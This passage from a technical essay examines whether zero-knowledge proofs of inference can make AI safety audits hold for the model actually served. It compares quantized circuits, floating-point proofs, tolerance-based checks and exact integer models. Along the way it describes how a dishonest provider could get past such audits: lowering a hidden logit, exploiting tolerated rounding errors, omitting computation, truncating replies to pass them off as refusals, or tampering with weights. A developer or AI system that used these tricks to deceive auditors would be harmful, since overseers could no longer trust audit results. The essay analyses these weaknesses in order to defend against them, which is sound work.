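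The scoring adds uncertainty. Qwen2.5-3B's measured shift was 6.2 points, but Kaya read a sample of the replies and estimated 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Kaya had cut replies off at 128 tokens, and many stopped just as the model began to comply. The judge and the human labels differed on 28% of the truncated replies but only 13% of the complete ones. Longer replies take longer to prove, so a cryptographic auditor will be tempted to cut them short too.

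### Bias that refusal tests miss

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (August 2026), Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact it was run on. The article draws on Ferrara's benchmark study *QuantiBias* (2026), which compressed Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits per weight to about 1. At every level, the model refused about 98% of harmful requests and avoided the stereotyped option in about 97% of multiple-choice questions. But when it answered open-ended requests in eight languages, an independent judge model found stereotypes in 23.8% of replies at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit.

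The article concludes that a compressed model can pass every test and still reach users "measurably more biased". The three percentages don't establish that, because they are nearly flat and the independent judge did not score the uncompressed model, so it is unclear how much of the bias was there before compression. A judge from the Qwen family found a steady rise from 4.2% to 7.8%, but these levels are much lower and Ferrara calls the increase provisional. A second set of prompts gives better support, with biased replies rising from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits under the independent judge. The evidence is firmer that refusal and multiple-choice tests would have missed the stereotypes at every precision.

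Ferrara explains the contrast with margins. If the original model favors the harmless continuation by a logit margin $m$, and rounding changes that margin by random amounts of typical size $\sigma$, then rounding reverses the choice with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. That probability is about 0.003% for a margin of $4\sigma$ and 16% for a margin of $\sigma$. Safety training rewards refusals directly, so they tend to have wide margins, but it gives models less training in avoiding stereotypes. The formula assumes that rounding has no preferred direction, but Kaya's experiments suggest that it often does for refusals.

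### How circuit models differ from ordinary quantized ones

Kaya, Kadadekar and Ferrara tested models with rounded weights. A circuit model also rounds its activations, which are more sensitive to rounding, and uses lookup tables and scales fixed in advance, but many circuit models store weights far more precisely than 4 bits. The models can be compared in nats per token, though only to an order of magnitude, because the measures and texts differ. Kaya's 8-bit versions lost at most 0.002 nats of likelihood on the original's own replies, and the 4-bit versions lost 0.038 to 0.144. Sable's increases in perplexity amount to 0.019 to 0.080 nats on Wikipedia text, which puts it in the range where refusals shifted. The 16-bit versions that Yoon and colleagues simulated had KL divergences of about 0.004 to 0.015, much closer to the 8-bit versions. However, the Llama with half-strength errors had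 lost only 0.005 nats when its compliance fell by 5.8 points.

Although the rounded weights are fixed, the errors in activations vary with the prompt. A jailbreak containing a strange string of characters is especially likely to push activations outside their calibrated ranges, so the audited model may differ most from the floating-point model on the prompts that matter most to a safety audit.

Clipping might garble an adversarial string and spoil the attack, so that the circuit model refuses where the original complies. It might also make a harmful prompt look harmless, as Zhang and colleagues observed, so that the circuit model complies more often than the original. The second error would probably come to light, because it would make the developer's model look worse than it is and the developer would object. Nobody has a reason to object to the first error, which would make the model look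 safer than it is. Studies of rounding barely apply to systems such as MPCFormer, which also retrain the weights.

The differences described so far are accidental. Researchers have also shown that a developer can deliberately make a model behave differently once quantized, so an auditor can't assume the two versions behave alike if the developer is uncooperative.

The most direct remedy is to give the circuit model and the original the same safety prompts and compare their replies in pairs, as Kaya did, with a second floating-point run as a baseline. The comparison takes much less time than the audit, because by Solberg's measurements proving a run of Sable's integer model takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run. Sable's proofs do not yet hide the weights, so its auditors can run both models themselves. If the weights are secret, the auditor has to trust the developer's report of the original's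 replies.

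## Can a proof cover the floating-point computation itself?

An auditor with a proof about the original model would not need a paired comparison or the developer's account of how the original replied. Such a proof is possible in principle, since a proof system can express any computation a computer can carry out. One obstacle is the size of the proof. Another is choosing which floating-point computation to prove, because a GPU does not follow the textbook version exactly.

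### One addition in BF16

BF16 stores a number as an 8-bit whole number (the 7 fraction bits plus a leading one) times a power of two. In this form 7.75 is $248 \times 2^{-5}$, and 0.30078125, the BF16 value closest to 0.3, is $154 \times 2^{-9}$. To add them inside a proof, the prover has to justify several steps without revealing the numbers:

1. **Align.** The exponents differ by 4, so 7.75 becomes $3{,}968 \times 2^{-9}$. The prover shows which exponent is larger and that it multiplied by the matching power of two.
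2. **Add.** $3{,}968 + 154 = 4{,}122$.
3. **Normalize.** The sum has 13 bits and BF16 has room for 8, so the exponent rises by 5. The prover shows that 4,122 lies between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}-1$.
4. **Round.** $4{,}122/32$ is 128.8, which rounds to 129. The prover shows that $4{,}122 + 16 - 32 \times 129 = 10$ lies between 0 and 31. An exact tie needs a separate rule.
5. **Check the range.** Rounding can carry into a ninth bit, and the exponent can leave its permitted range. Here neither happens, and the result is $129 \times 2^{-4}$, or 8.0625.

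If the numbers have opposite signs, their leading bits can cancel, and the result may have to shift left by any number of places. The circuit must provide for all these cases in advance.

In fixed point with a scale of 1/256, the same addition is $1{,}984 + 77 = 2{,}061$. Proving it takes almost no computation. In R1CS, a common format for proofs, each constraint requires the product of two weighted sums to equal a third, so an extra addition just adds a term to an existing sum. For floating point, *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites circuits of 2,456 Boolean gates for one single-precision addition and 8,854 for one multiplication. In double precision, the 64-bit format, the counts are 15,637 and 44,899.

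### Exact rounding or an error bound

Researchers have tried to lower that cost in two ways. Garg and others (2022), in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations*, supplied the relative-error model that Riasi and colleagues later adopted. For an addition, a check of this kind accepts a result $c$ if

$$|c - (a+b)| \le \delta\,|a+b|,$$

which avoids proving the rounding bit by bit. But the result need not be bit-exact. Correct rounding in BF16 can cause a relative error of up to about 1/256, so $\delta$ has to be about that large. If the true sum is 15.6, the correct BF16 result is 15.625, but its lower neighbour 15.5625 is off by only 0.24% and passes too.

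Ernstberger and others (2025) wrote circuits that exactly follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. The circuits were written for proofs about a person's location, but later work on neural networks has reused them for matrix products.

Riasi and colleagues combine both approaches in a system called ZIP, which works in double precision. It uses Ernstberger's circuits for the linear layers and an error bound for functions such as GELU. For a single input, ZIP uses 5,830 R1CS constraints for GELU, whereas writing the function out in exact double-precision steps would take about 6.8 million.

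For each GELU, the server computes the output $y$ in ordinary floating point and passes it to the next layer. It also evaluates a polynomial $p$ that approximates GELU near the input $x$, with coefficients from a public table of 70 entries. It then proves that

$$|y - p(x)| \le \delta\,|p(x)|.$$

The polynomial therefore serves only as a check, and its error does not enter the network's results. The verifier must not learn which piece of the curve the server used, since that would reveal something about $x$. Extra constraints force the server to use all the coefficients of one piece, in order. Otherwise, a dishonest server could combine coefficients from several pieces into its own polynomial.

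### What ZIP costs and what it guarantees

Riasi and colleagues ran ZIP on a 48-core server with two small models.

| Model | Task | Parameters | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 14–21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| mini-BERT | Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 11 million | 37 hours | 51 minutes |

The range for LeNet-5 covers three activation functions, of which GELU is the slowest. For mini-BERT, the linear layers took 34.5 of the 37 hours. In secure computation the nonlinear functions take most of the time, but in floating point every addition in a matrix product is slow, and there are far more of these additions than nonlinear function evaluations.

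The LeNet-5 times also depend on a shortcut for checking matrix products, without which proving takes 40 to 47 minutes. To check an integer matrix product $C = AB$, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which is much less work than recomputing $C$. Floating-point sums can change with the order of addition, so $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ can differ in their last digits even when the server is honest, and ZIP allows a small tolerance.

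ZIP leaves a dishonest server more freedom than the phrase "high precision" suggests. For GELU, $\delta$ is 9%. The correct output for an input of 1 is 0.841, but a server could claim anything from roughly 0.77 to 0.92 and still produce a valid proof. The bound is probably this loose because GELU is tiny for negative inputs (−0.0001 at −4), where a polynomial can hardly achieve a small relative error. zkLLM's GELU formula gives 0.846 for an input of 1, and every server has to use that value. So an honest server computes GELU more accurately with ZIP, but a dishonest one has less freedom with zkLLM. ZIP's $\delta$ is 0.9% for the exponential and the inverse square root, and 0.09% for the activation functions ELU and SELU.

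Riasi and colleagues acknowledge this freedom and argue that the bound prevents arbitrary outputs. Their experiments do not measure how much a server could change the final answer by exploiting this freedom in thousands of activations at once.

The paper's case for floating point rests partly on accuracy. mini-BERT scored 85.65% in double precision and 77.14% in fixed point. On the UTKFace photographs, an age-estimation network was off by an average of about 6.2 years in double precision, while the fixed-point version failed to converge. The paper gives no bit width for its fixed-point baseline, and a coarse format could explain why these losses are much larger than those of most other conversions. BOLT's private version of BERT-base, for example, stayed within about a point of the original on SST-2. The mini-BERT result is therefore poor evidence that fixed point itself lowers accuracy by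 eight points.

### Sixty-seven days for one token

Yoon and colleagues give the best estimate of the time and memory needed to prove a large language model's floating-point computation. They compared two ways of proving the seven matrix products in one block of Qwen2.5-14B for a single token. Ernstberger's floating-point circuits would take an estimated 33.9 hours, while DeepProve with 16-bit integers took 95 seconds, almost 1,300 times less. For all 48 blocks, the floating-point proof would take about 67 days, excluding softmax, SiLU, RMSNorm and the attention scores. Peak memory was 73 to 139 times higher in floating point.

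Only the integer times are full measurements. For floating point, Yoon and colleagues proved eight output columns of each product and scaled the time up to the full width of 1,024 to 13,824 columns. Undoing that scaling gives about 19 seconds for eight columns of 5,120 terms each and 42 seconds for eight columns of 13,824 terms. The longer columns have 2.7 times as many terms but took only 2.2 times as long. If the difference comes from a fixed overhead in each run, scaling up counted that overhead hundreds of times, and the true time for a block would be nearer 26 hours than 34.

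The floating-point and integer proofs also come from different proof systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arithmetic. DeepProve is designed for neural networks, while Ernstberger's circuits are general-purpose. Better engineering could narrow the gap but probably not close it, because floating-point proofs would still need extra checks for exponents and rounding.

At 67 days per token, proving a thousand refusals of 100 tokens each would take about 18,500 years on one such machine. Riasi and colleagues expect a 100-fold speedup for ZIP from spreading the work over many machines, and perhaps a 600-fold one from custom chips. Even if both speedups applied here and could be fully combined, the audit would take nearly four months.

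### Double precision is not what the GPU computes

Even if proofs in double precision took less computation, they would still describe a different calculation from the one that produced the developer's replies. Converting BF16 weights to double precision is exact, but later steps give different results. In FP32, which GPU programs typically use for running totals, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, whereas double precision gives 16,777,217. The GPU also usually rounds activations back to BF16 after each layer, which a double-precision circuit does not do.

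Two programs that use the same number format can still get different results if they keep intermediate values at different precisions. The square of 1.0078125 is 1.01568604, which BF16 rounds to 1.015625. If the next step subtracts 1.015625, a program that rounded the product first gets zero, and one that kept the product in FP32 gets 0.00006. Results also depend on the order of addition, which can change with the load on the server.

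The double-precision result is usually more accurate, but the auditor wants to know what the original model does, including its rounding errors. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, most complete greedy outputs differed between BF16 and FP32, and a double-precision circuit would presumably match BF16 no more often than FP32 does. Such a circuit would avoid the errors caused by 8-bit scales and badly spaced tables, but it would still be a circuit model with its own fidelity gap.

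To match the GPU bit for bit, the circuit has to follow the GPU program's order of addition, its internal formats and any rounding specific to the chip. BF16 arithmetic is easier to match than double precision in one respect, because only the additions need rounding. The product of two 8-bit significands has at most 16 bits and FP32 has room for 24, so BF16 products are exact except at the extremes of the exponent range.

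### Proving a sample of the GPU's steps

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes a system for proving training steps computed natively in BF16 and FP32. It uses a zkVM, which can prove the execution of ordinary programs, and adds special circuits for BF16 multiplication and accumulation. The developer publishes commitments to intermediate results while the GPUs run. If an auditor later challenges a training step, the developer reruns it, supplies the intermediate values in secret, and proves that they match the commitments. The zkVM then checks randomly chosen entries of the matrix products instead of recomputing the whole step.

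Sampling makes floating point affordable. At the speed of Ernstberger's circuits in Yoon and colleagues' test, one entry with 5,120 terms takes a little over two seconds to prove, so 300 entries would take about 12 minutes. If 1% of all entries were wrong, a sample of 300 would miss them only

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

of the time. This suits training, where a developer who used different data or a different procedure would change a great many values.

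An audit of replies is harder to protect this way, because a single false value can change a token. In a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a dishonest developer could lower the logit of the true greedy token so that another token wins. The auditor can always ask for a proof of the winner's logit, but does not know which of the other 149,999 logits the developer lowered, and 300 random checks would find it about once in 500 attempts. A guarantee would require a proof covering every logit and the layers below.

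The design uses lookup tables for activation functions, which suits BF16. A 16-bit format has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list every possible BF16 input to SiLU or GELU with the exact output the GPU would return. No range needs to be calibrated, and no input falls between entries. The evenly spaced table that ruined Qwen2.5-7B had just as many entries, but BF16 values are much denser near zero. RMSNorm would still need another method if the GPU computes the mean square in FP32, which has over four billion values.

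A bit-exact proof also requires the GPUs to give the same result every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that meeting this requirement slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. When several GPUs share one matrix product, the existing deterministic settings for combining their results reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and the researchers propose custom software instead. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. Their work does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, and the targets for the complete system have not been confirmed by measurement.

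Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the gap between integer proofs and GPU execution acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove which operations took place. That may be right for a customer who wants to know which model replied, but it is less convincing for a safety audit, because rounding alone has shifted refusal rates.

### Floating point for the nonlinear steps only

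In August 2026 the Israeli startup Attestable announced a prover that combines floating-point and integer arithmetic. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of the launch by the IT company noze, reports that, according to Attestable's technical post, the prover proves all nonlinear operations in floating point and converts matrix products to 8-bit integers, with scales chosen at run time. Attestable also claims in the post to use floating point for "almost all of the operations during inference". This can be true only if it is counting kinds of operation rather than individual operations, because in one block of Qwen2.5-14B each token requires about 275 million multiplications in the matrix products and only 13,824 evaluations of the nonlinear function SiLU.

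This imbalance also makes the design plausible. The nonlinear steps are so few that a proof can use hundreds or thousands of constraints for each. Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU, with a 16,000-token sequence. FlashProve, which proves an integer model, reaches about 110 tokens per second on the same type of GPU, according to Help Net Security, but its model uses only 17 billion parameters per token. The two speeds are similar after adjusting for model size, so floating-point nonlinear steps would add little time if Attestable's figures are right.

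Outsiders can't check whether they are. FlashProve's code is public, but as of 12 August noze had found no public software for rerunning Attestable's benchmarks. The post labels them alpha results. It does not name the proof system or publish a security analysis, the total proving time or the memory required. The quoted statements also don't specify whether "floating point" means BF16, FP32 or something else, or whether the proof establishes exact rounding or, like ZIP's, a result within some error bound. Attestable has a commercial interest in the claim. It raised \$20 million from investors that month, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*.

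Even if the claim holds, the floating-point part covers the steps where a careful conversion loses the least accuracy. Yoon and colleagues traced most of the remaining divergence in their repaired 16-bit models to the linear layers, and Solberg gained nothing by computing softmax in floating point. Computing the nonlinear steps exactly does rule out failures like the RMSNorm table. But the matrix products stay at 8 bits, much as in Solberg's simulated INT8 format. That format chose a different token from the original model at 4.5% to 7.6% of positions, and Attestable's version of Gemma may do so about as often.

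## Can a proof accept a normal floating-point run within a stated tolerance?

Proving every rounding step a GPU performs takes far too long for a large language model. A verifier could instead accept an ordinary run if the result of each operation is within a stated tolerance of the correct one. The developer could then keep its usual GPU programs and number formats, and the proof would apply to the run that produced the reply.

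### Checking each operation against its own inputs

The developer runs the model, records its intermediate values and publishes a commitment to the record. Let $\hat x_{k-1}$ be the recorded input of operation $k$ and $\hat x_k$ its recorded output. The check recomputes the operation $f_k$ accurately from the recorded input and requires

$$|\hat x_k - f_k(\hat x_{k-1})| \le \tau_k.$$

Suppose rounding in the first 50 layers has shifted a value from 2.00 to 2.03. The check of the next operation starts from 2.03, so its limit $\tau_k$ has to cover only the rounding in that operation. The limits therefore don't multiply from layer to layer, unlike in a bound for the whole network.

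If the record contained only each layer's input and output, the limit would have to cover several operations in a row. For Qwen3-0.6B, Song found that such a limit would typically be about $7 \times 10^{87}$ times as large as the change the layer makes, so any output would pass. FlashProve-Next therefore records the inputs of every matrix product and attention step, which is about seven times as many values.

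### The limit for one dot product

Let $u$ be the largest relative error that one rounding can cause, and let $n$ be the number of roundings that a term in the sum can pass through. The computed dot product $\hat s$ then differs from the exact one, $s$, by at most

$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma_n \sum_i |a_i b_i|, \qquad \gamma_n = \frac{nu}{1-nu}.$$

For FP32, $u$ is $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006. For BF16 it is $2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%.

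An example is a sum of 5,120 products of BF16 numbers. The products have an average magnitude of 0.01, so their absolute values add up to 51.2, and their exact sum is 3.004. Each product is exact in FP32, so only the additions round. If the GPU program adds one product at a time, the earliest ones pass through 5,119 roundings, and the limit on the rounding error is 0.0156. But GPUs add many numbers in parallel, so each product passes through fewer roundings. Song's default settings assume at most $n/16 + 64$ roundings for $n$ products, which is 384 here and lowers the limit to 0.0012. Storing the result in BF16 can add another 3.004/256, or 0.0117, for a total of 0.0129.

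BF16 values near 3 are 1/64 apart. With a limit of 0.0129, the check accepts only 3.0 and 3.015625, the BF16 values on either side of the exact sum. With the limit for one-at-a-time addition, it would accept four.

A fixed percentage of the result would not work as a limit. If positive and negative products nearly cancel, the exact sum might be 0.001 while the products' absolute values add up to 51.2. The error in an honest FP32 run can be as large as 0.0012, which is more than the result itself. Song proves that every fixed relative tolerance fails in cases like this. The formula adapts because it uses the operation's actual inputs.

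### Settling a dispute over one operation

In TAO, the system that Yao and colleagues built, nobody checks an operation unless someone objects to the result. It works in four steps:

1. The model's owner commits to the weights, the network's list of operations and an error threshold for each operation.
2. A provider runs the model, commits to the input and output, and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, the result stands.
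3. A challenger who has rerun the model and found too large a difference can open a dispute. The provider divides the operations into consecutive groups and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger picks the first group whose output is too far from its own, and the provider divides that group again. This continues until one operation is left, with inputs that both sides accept.
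4. If the provider's result for that operation breaks the theoretical rounding limit, the provider loses. If it doesn't, a committee can rerun the operation and vote, using the tighter measured threshold. The loser forfeits its deposit.

With two groups per round, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds on the four models tested. The challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of an ordinary run of the model. When nobody objects, the only slowdown comes from GPU settings that make results more repeatable, which added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B.

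To set the measured thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences between any two GPUs, and multiplied them by three. On 1,000 honest inputs, the system raised no false disputes, so the false-dispute rate on similar inputs is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Jailbreak prompts could produce larger differences than the 50 ordinary inputs did. The tests used only FP32, and new hardware or software may need new thresholds.

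Like Karvonen and colleagues' DiFR method, TAO needs a verifier with access to the weights. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret could allow only an authorized auditor to act as challenger.

### How far tolerated errors can move the output

Rounding errors in an honest run mostly cancel, but a dishonest provider could choose errors that all push the output the same way. Yao and colleagues tested this by using an optimizer to search for errors within the tolerance that would make a model choose a given target class or token. The table shows how often the search succeeded for the fifth of targets that were closest to the original choice.

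| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Theoretical, treating errors as random | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A limit that no honest run can exceed may therefore be loose enough to let a dishonest provider change the answer. The measured thresholds did much better, but the 0% for Qwen3-8B is less reassuring than it looks because the experiment hardly tested near-ties. The targets were picked at random from each fifth of the vocabulary, and even the closest fifth contains about 30,000 of the roughly 150,000 tokens, so a target was hardly ever the runner-up. The published averages imply that these targets started about 18 nats behind the original choice. Tolerated errors closed that gap by 0.8 nats on average, or by 2 nats with thresholds three times as wide, which could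 be enough to reverse a choice between two nearly tied tokens. For such cases, Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-break rule in advance, so that honest runs agree on the token.

### Proving random samples of a run

FlashProve-Next, which is a different system from Anthropic's FlashProve, keeps the weights secret. Song describes the following procedure:

1. Before offering the service, the developer publishes a commitment to the served system, from its weights to its sampling rule, and to the rounding limits for each kind of operation.
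2. The model answers requests in its usual number format, such as BF16 or FP8, while added software records the inputs and outputs of its operations.
3. After each reply, the developer commits to the record. A hash of that commitment and the visible reply then selects blocks of computation and generated tokens to check. Blocks that need more computation are more likely to be selected.
4. For each selected block, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the weights match the published commitment and that the recorded output is within its limit. For each selected token, the proof recomputes the logits from the model's last recorded vector and shows that the sampling rule could have produced that token.

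The selection depends on the commitment, so the developer cannot find out which blocks it will have to prove and compute only those correctly.

Song uses worst-case limits, even though measured thresholds are tighter, because a failed proof of an honest run can leak information. Whether the proof failed would depend on hidden values inside the model, so someone who sent enough requests could learn about those values. Worst-case limits prevent these failures as long as the GPU programs round as the developer declared.

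The samples come from three pools: the computation for the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the generated tokens. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply accounts for about 5% of the computation. If there were a single pool and the proof tolerated errors in up to half of it, the whole reply could be wrong.

By default, the system takes 105 samples from each pool. If at least half of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss the bad part with a probability of at most $2^{-105}$. Song assumes that a dishonest developer can try up to $2^{64}$ times to get a favourable selection, which raises the probability of success to at most

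$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}.$$

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to the record of a run and opens only a few entries, along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts the prover's work from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. The method relies on dissimilar models leaving clearly different records, as they did in the paper's experiments with ResNet-18 classifiers and Llama-2-7B. Two versions of one model with slightly different safety training might leave similar records, so the method seems better suited to catching a provider that has swapped in a quite different model. Anchuri and colleagues recommend it for settings with many repeated queries, or with penalties for providers who are caught cheating.

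### Do honest runs pass?

In Song's first calibration, none of the 392,928 blocks from Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B exceeded its error limit. The largest error reached 99.4% of the limit, which is expected because storing values in BF16 can introduce as much error as the limit allows for it. A second calibration covered five models of up to 30 billion parameters, some in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. It produced no false rejections in about 1.85 million matrix-product and expert blocks or in 1.96 million rows of other operations.

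If the 1.85 million results are independent, the false rejection rate is below about 1.6 per million blocks, with 95% confidence. A proof that checks 210 blocks could still fail for up to about one in 3,000 honest replies. Song's target is one failure in a million replies, which these results are too few to confirm, so support for it depends mainly on the mathematical argument and on the GPU programs behaving as declared.

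Normal floating-point runs do not always stay within the limits. With PyTorch's default settings, some matrix products kept partial sums in BF16 instead of FP32 while the model was reading a prompt. In Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of matrix product exceeded their limits by a factor of up to 31. Changing the partial-sum setting and computing the logits in FP32 fixed the problem and slowed the service by 1.2% to 2.7%. Song also had to correct the limit for SiLU, because PyTorch's version returns exactly zero for inputs below about −88.7. A developer who uses FlashProve-Next may therefore have to change its serving software slightly, and an auditor who tested the model earlier should check that the test used the same settings.

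In an experiment, the limits were tight enough to detect a change of number format. When Song simulated FP8 weights in a model committed as BF16, every affected matrix product exceeded its limit, typically by a factor of 55 to 312. The limits don't guarantee that every such change would be caught.

### How large a model has Song proven?

| Model | Samples | Total time for one proof |
|---|---|---|
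| Qwen3-0.6B, earlier prover | 315 | 3,878 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer prover | 153 | 570 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer prover | 6 | 273 s |

The newer prover ran on a larger GPU and used a mode in which someone else supplies the random seed, so it needed fewer samples. It took about 103 times as long as generating the reply, compared with about 1,000 times for the earlier one. To keep the total work manageable, Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, chosen at random.

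The largest model with a full set of samples is Qwen3-0.6B, at about 600 million parameters. The Qwen3-4B proof is only a development test. It samples two tokens, so about a quarter of the time it would miss a reply in which half of the tokens were wrong. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only a set of matrix-product pieces with public weights, without connecting them to the model's output. By comparison, Solberg's integer system handles models with 32 billion parameters.

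All these results come from a single-author preprint by Song, who has published the code and used a proof-checking program to verify much of the mathematics, but not the rounding limits for floating-point operations. There is also no complete proof yet that the newer prover hides the weights.

### What the thresholds leave open

The auditor with a thousand refusals benefits mainly because there is no circuit model. The proof covers the run that produced each reply, including the hidden prompt and the random sampling, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate separately how often converting the model to a circuit changes a verdict.

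However, the auditor loses certainty about individual replies. At the default thresholds, a proof can be valid even if just under half of the weighted computation is outside its limits and just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. That is strict enough to expose a provider that has answered with a cheaper model, since nearly all of the computation would be wrong. But a refusal can depend on a single token. If one token in a 500-token reply broke the rule, 105 random samples would miss it

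$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{105} \approx 81\%$$

of the time.

The developer can lower the thresholds from 50% to 10%, but this takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as long. Lowering them to a single token in 500 would take about 36,000 samples from the token pool alone, so it would be simpler to check every token. Checking every token would still only tie each one to the model's last recorded vector. To cover the computation behind that vector, the developer would also have to prove every block.

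An auditor can learn more from the whole set of replies than from any one of them. Suppose the auditor supplies the random seed after the developer has committed to each run, so the developer can't retry. Each proof checks 51 tokens of a 500-token reply, so it has about a 10% chance of checking a single bad token. If 30 of the thousand replies each contained one bad token, the chance that at least one proof would fail would be about 95%. If all the proofs are valid, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 30 replies, or 3%, contain a token that broke the rule. This method gives much weaker assurance about errors in the computation, because a 500-token reply involves tens of thousands of blocks.

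Song states that two runs can pass every check and still produce different tokens. A proven refusal therefore shows that one permitted run refused, but another might not have. Computing the logits in FP32 reduces this variation in the final choice of token. Song estimates the remaining uncertainty at about 0.0025 nats at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.08 to 0.24 nats in BF16. These figures cover only the last step, and tolerated errors in earlier layers can shift the logits further.

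Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check. When two experts' scores are tied, either choice is within tolerance, however much it changes the result. In Song's tests, the check detected a swapped expert for only 11.5% of tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38% in gpt-oss-20b.

Long prompts also let a provider omit more of the computation. By Song's upper estimate for Qwen3-4B, it could omit 12% to 15% at 4,096 tokens and 52% to 55% at 32,768 without breaking any limit. Recording one more number for each attention head would lower the range at 32,768 tokens to 33% to 37%. Any resulting errors would be no larger than those allowed for rounding, so the omissions matter more to a customer paying for the full computation than to a safety auditor.

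However, errors within the tolerance can still be harmful. Song cites research showing that someone who tampers with a model's weights can make ordinary rounding differences change its output. A proof of this kind would accept such a model, because its weights match the commitment and its operations stay within the allowed error.

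## What happens if the developer serves the exact model that was proven?

A tolerance lets the developer keep its floating-point model, but two runs within the tolerance can still give different answers. Solberg proposes giving up floating point instead. The developer converts the network to integers once, auditors test this integer model, and the developer uses it to answer users. A proof can then show that a served answer matches the model's output bit for bit. If the model refuses one of the auditor's thousand dangerous requests under greedy decoding, a user who sends the same request with the same system prompt gets an identical refusal.

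If the developer serves the circuit model itself, the fidelity gap between that model and the served system is zero for every answer with a valid proof. The original BF16 model may still behave differently, but users never interact with it. The difference lowers the quality of the product without weakening the audit.

### A rule for every source of variation

The proposal works only if every computer that runs the integer function produces the same tokens. Sable, Solberg's system, applies a fixed rule wherever floating-point runs can diverge.

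The proven model multiplies 8-bit integers in its matrix products and keeps exact sums, so the order of addition has no effect. Batch size, GPU type and kernel choice can change how fast a reply arrives but not its content. Floating-point hardware can also add small integers exactly, because FP32 can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, as long as the totals stay below that limit. Sable's serving engine computes attention this way.

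Exact sums also let the prover check a finished reply in one pass, processing the prompt and reply together, even though the model generates the reply one token at a time. In Sable, both methods produce the same integers, whereas in floating point they often use different kernels and can produce different logits.

The scales are powers of two, so no floating-point scale factor can round differently on another chip. Rescaling always rounds halves up. Exponentials and SiLU come from public tables whose entries are the integers nearest to the exact values. When an exact value falls very close to a rounding boundary, Solberg recomputes it to 60 digits, so the tables don't depend on the computer that made them.

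RMSNorm needs one over a square root, the function whose evenly spaced table ruined Qwen2.5-7B. Sable first separates out a power of four. It adds up the squares of a vector's entries, plus one, and writes the total as

$$\Sigma = 4^E\,\delta + \rho, \qquad 16{,}384 \le \delta < 65{,}536,$$

where $\rho$ is a remainder smaller than $4^E$. Only $\delta$ goes to the table. If $\Sigma$ is 1,000,000, then $E = 2$ and $\delta = 62{,}500$, and the table returns $127 \times 2^{15}/\sqrt{62{,}500}$, or 16,646. An entry of 100 becomes $100 \times 16{,}646/2^{15} = 50.8$, which rounds to 51. The output's scale is 1/508, so 51 stands for 0.1004, and the exact value of $100/\sqrt{\Sigma}$ is 0.1. The table has only 49,152 entries, but dropping the remainder changes the multiplier by at most about 0.003%, however large or small the vector is. The division in softmax works the same way, with a power of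 two and a table of reciprocals.

Sable's logits are multiples of 1/256, so two tokens can tie exactly. A tie between tokens goes to the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, and a tie between experts goes to the expert with the lower number.

For random sampling, the server must not be able to choose its own luck. The user sends a random number, and Sable hashes it with the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings to get the seed. At temperature $T$, a token whose logit is $d$ below the highest gets the integer weight

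$$p = \mathrm{round}\!\left(4{,}096\, e^{-d/T}\right).$$

Suppose three tokens have $d = 0$, 0.5 and 2 at a temperature of 1. Their weights are 4,096, 2,484 and 554, which add up to 7,134. The seed and the token's position determine a number $u$ between 0 and $2^{30}-1$. If $u$ is 700 million, then $7{,}134\,u/2^{30}$ rounds down to 4,650. The first token covers 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 6,579, so the model outputs the second, and anyone with the same seed and logits gets the same token.

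The rounding gives zero weight to any token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one, so Sable never chooses such a token, though a floating-point model occasionally would. A server could still refuse to answer until a user's random number gives a favorable seed, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals.

The proof also covers where the reply ends. Otherwise, a developer could cut off "I shouldn't explain this, but here is how" after the first clause and give it to the auditor as a refusal. The verifier must see the model's full input, including any system prompt, so a provider that keeps its system prompt secret can't currently use Sable.

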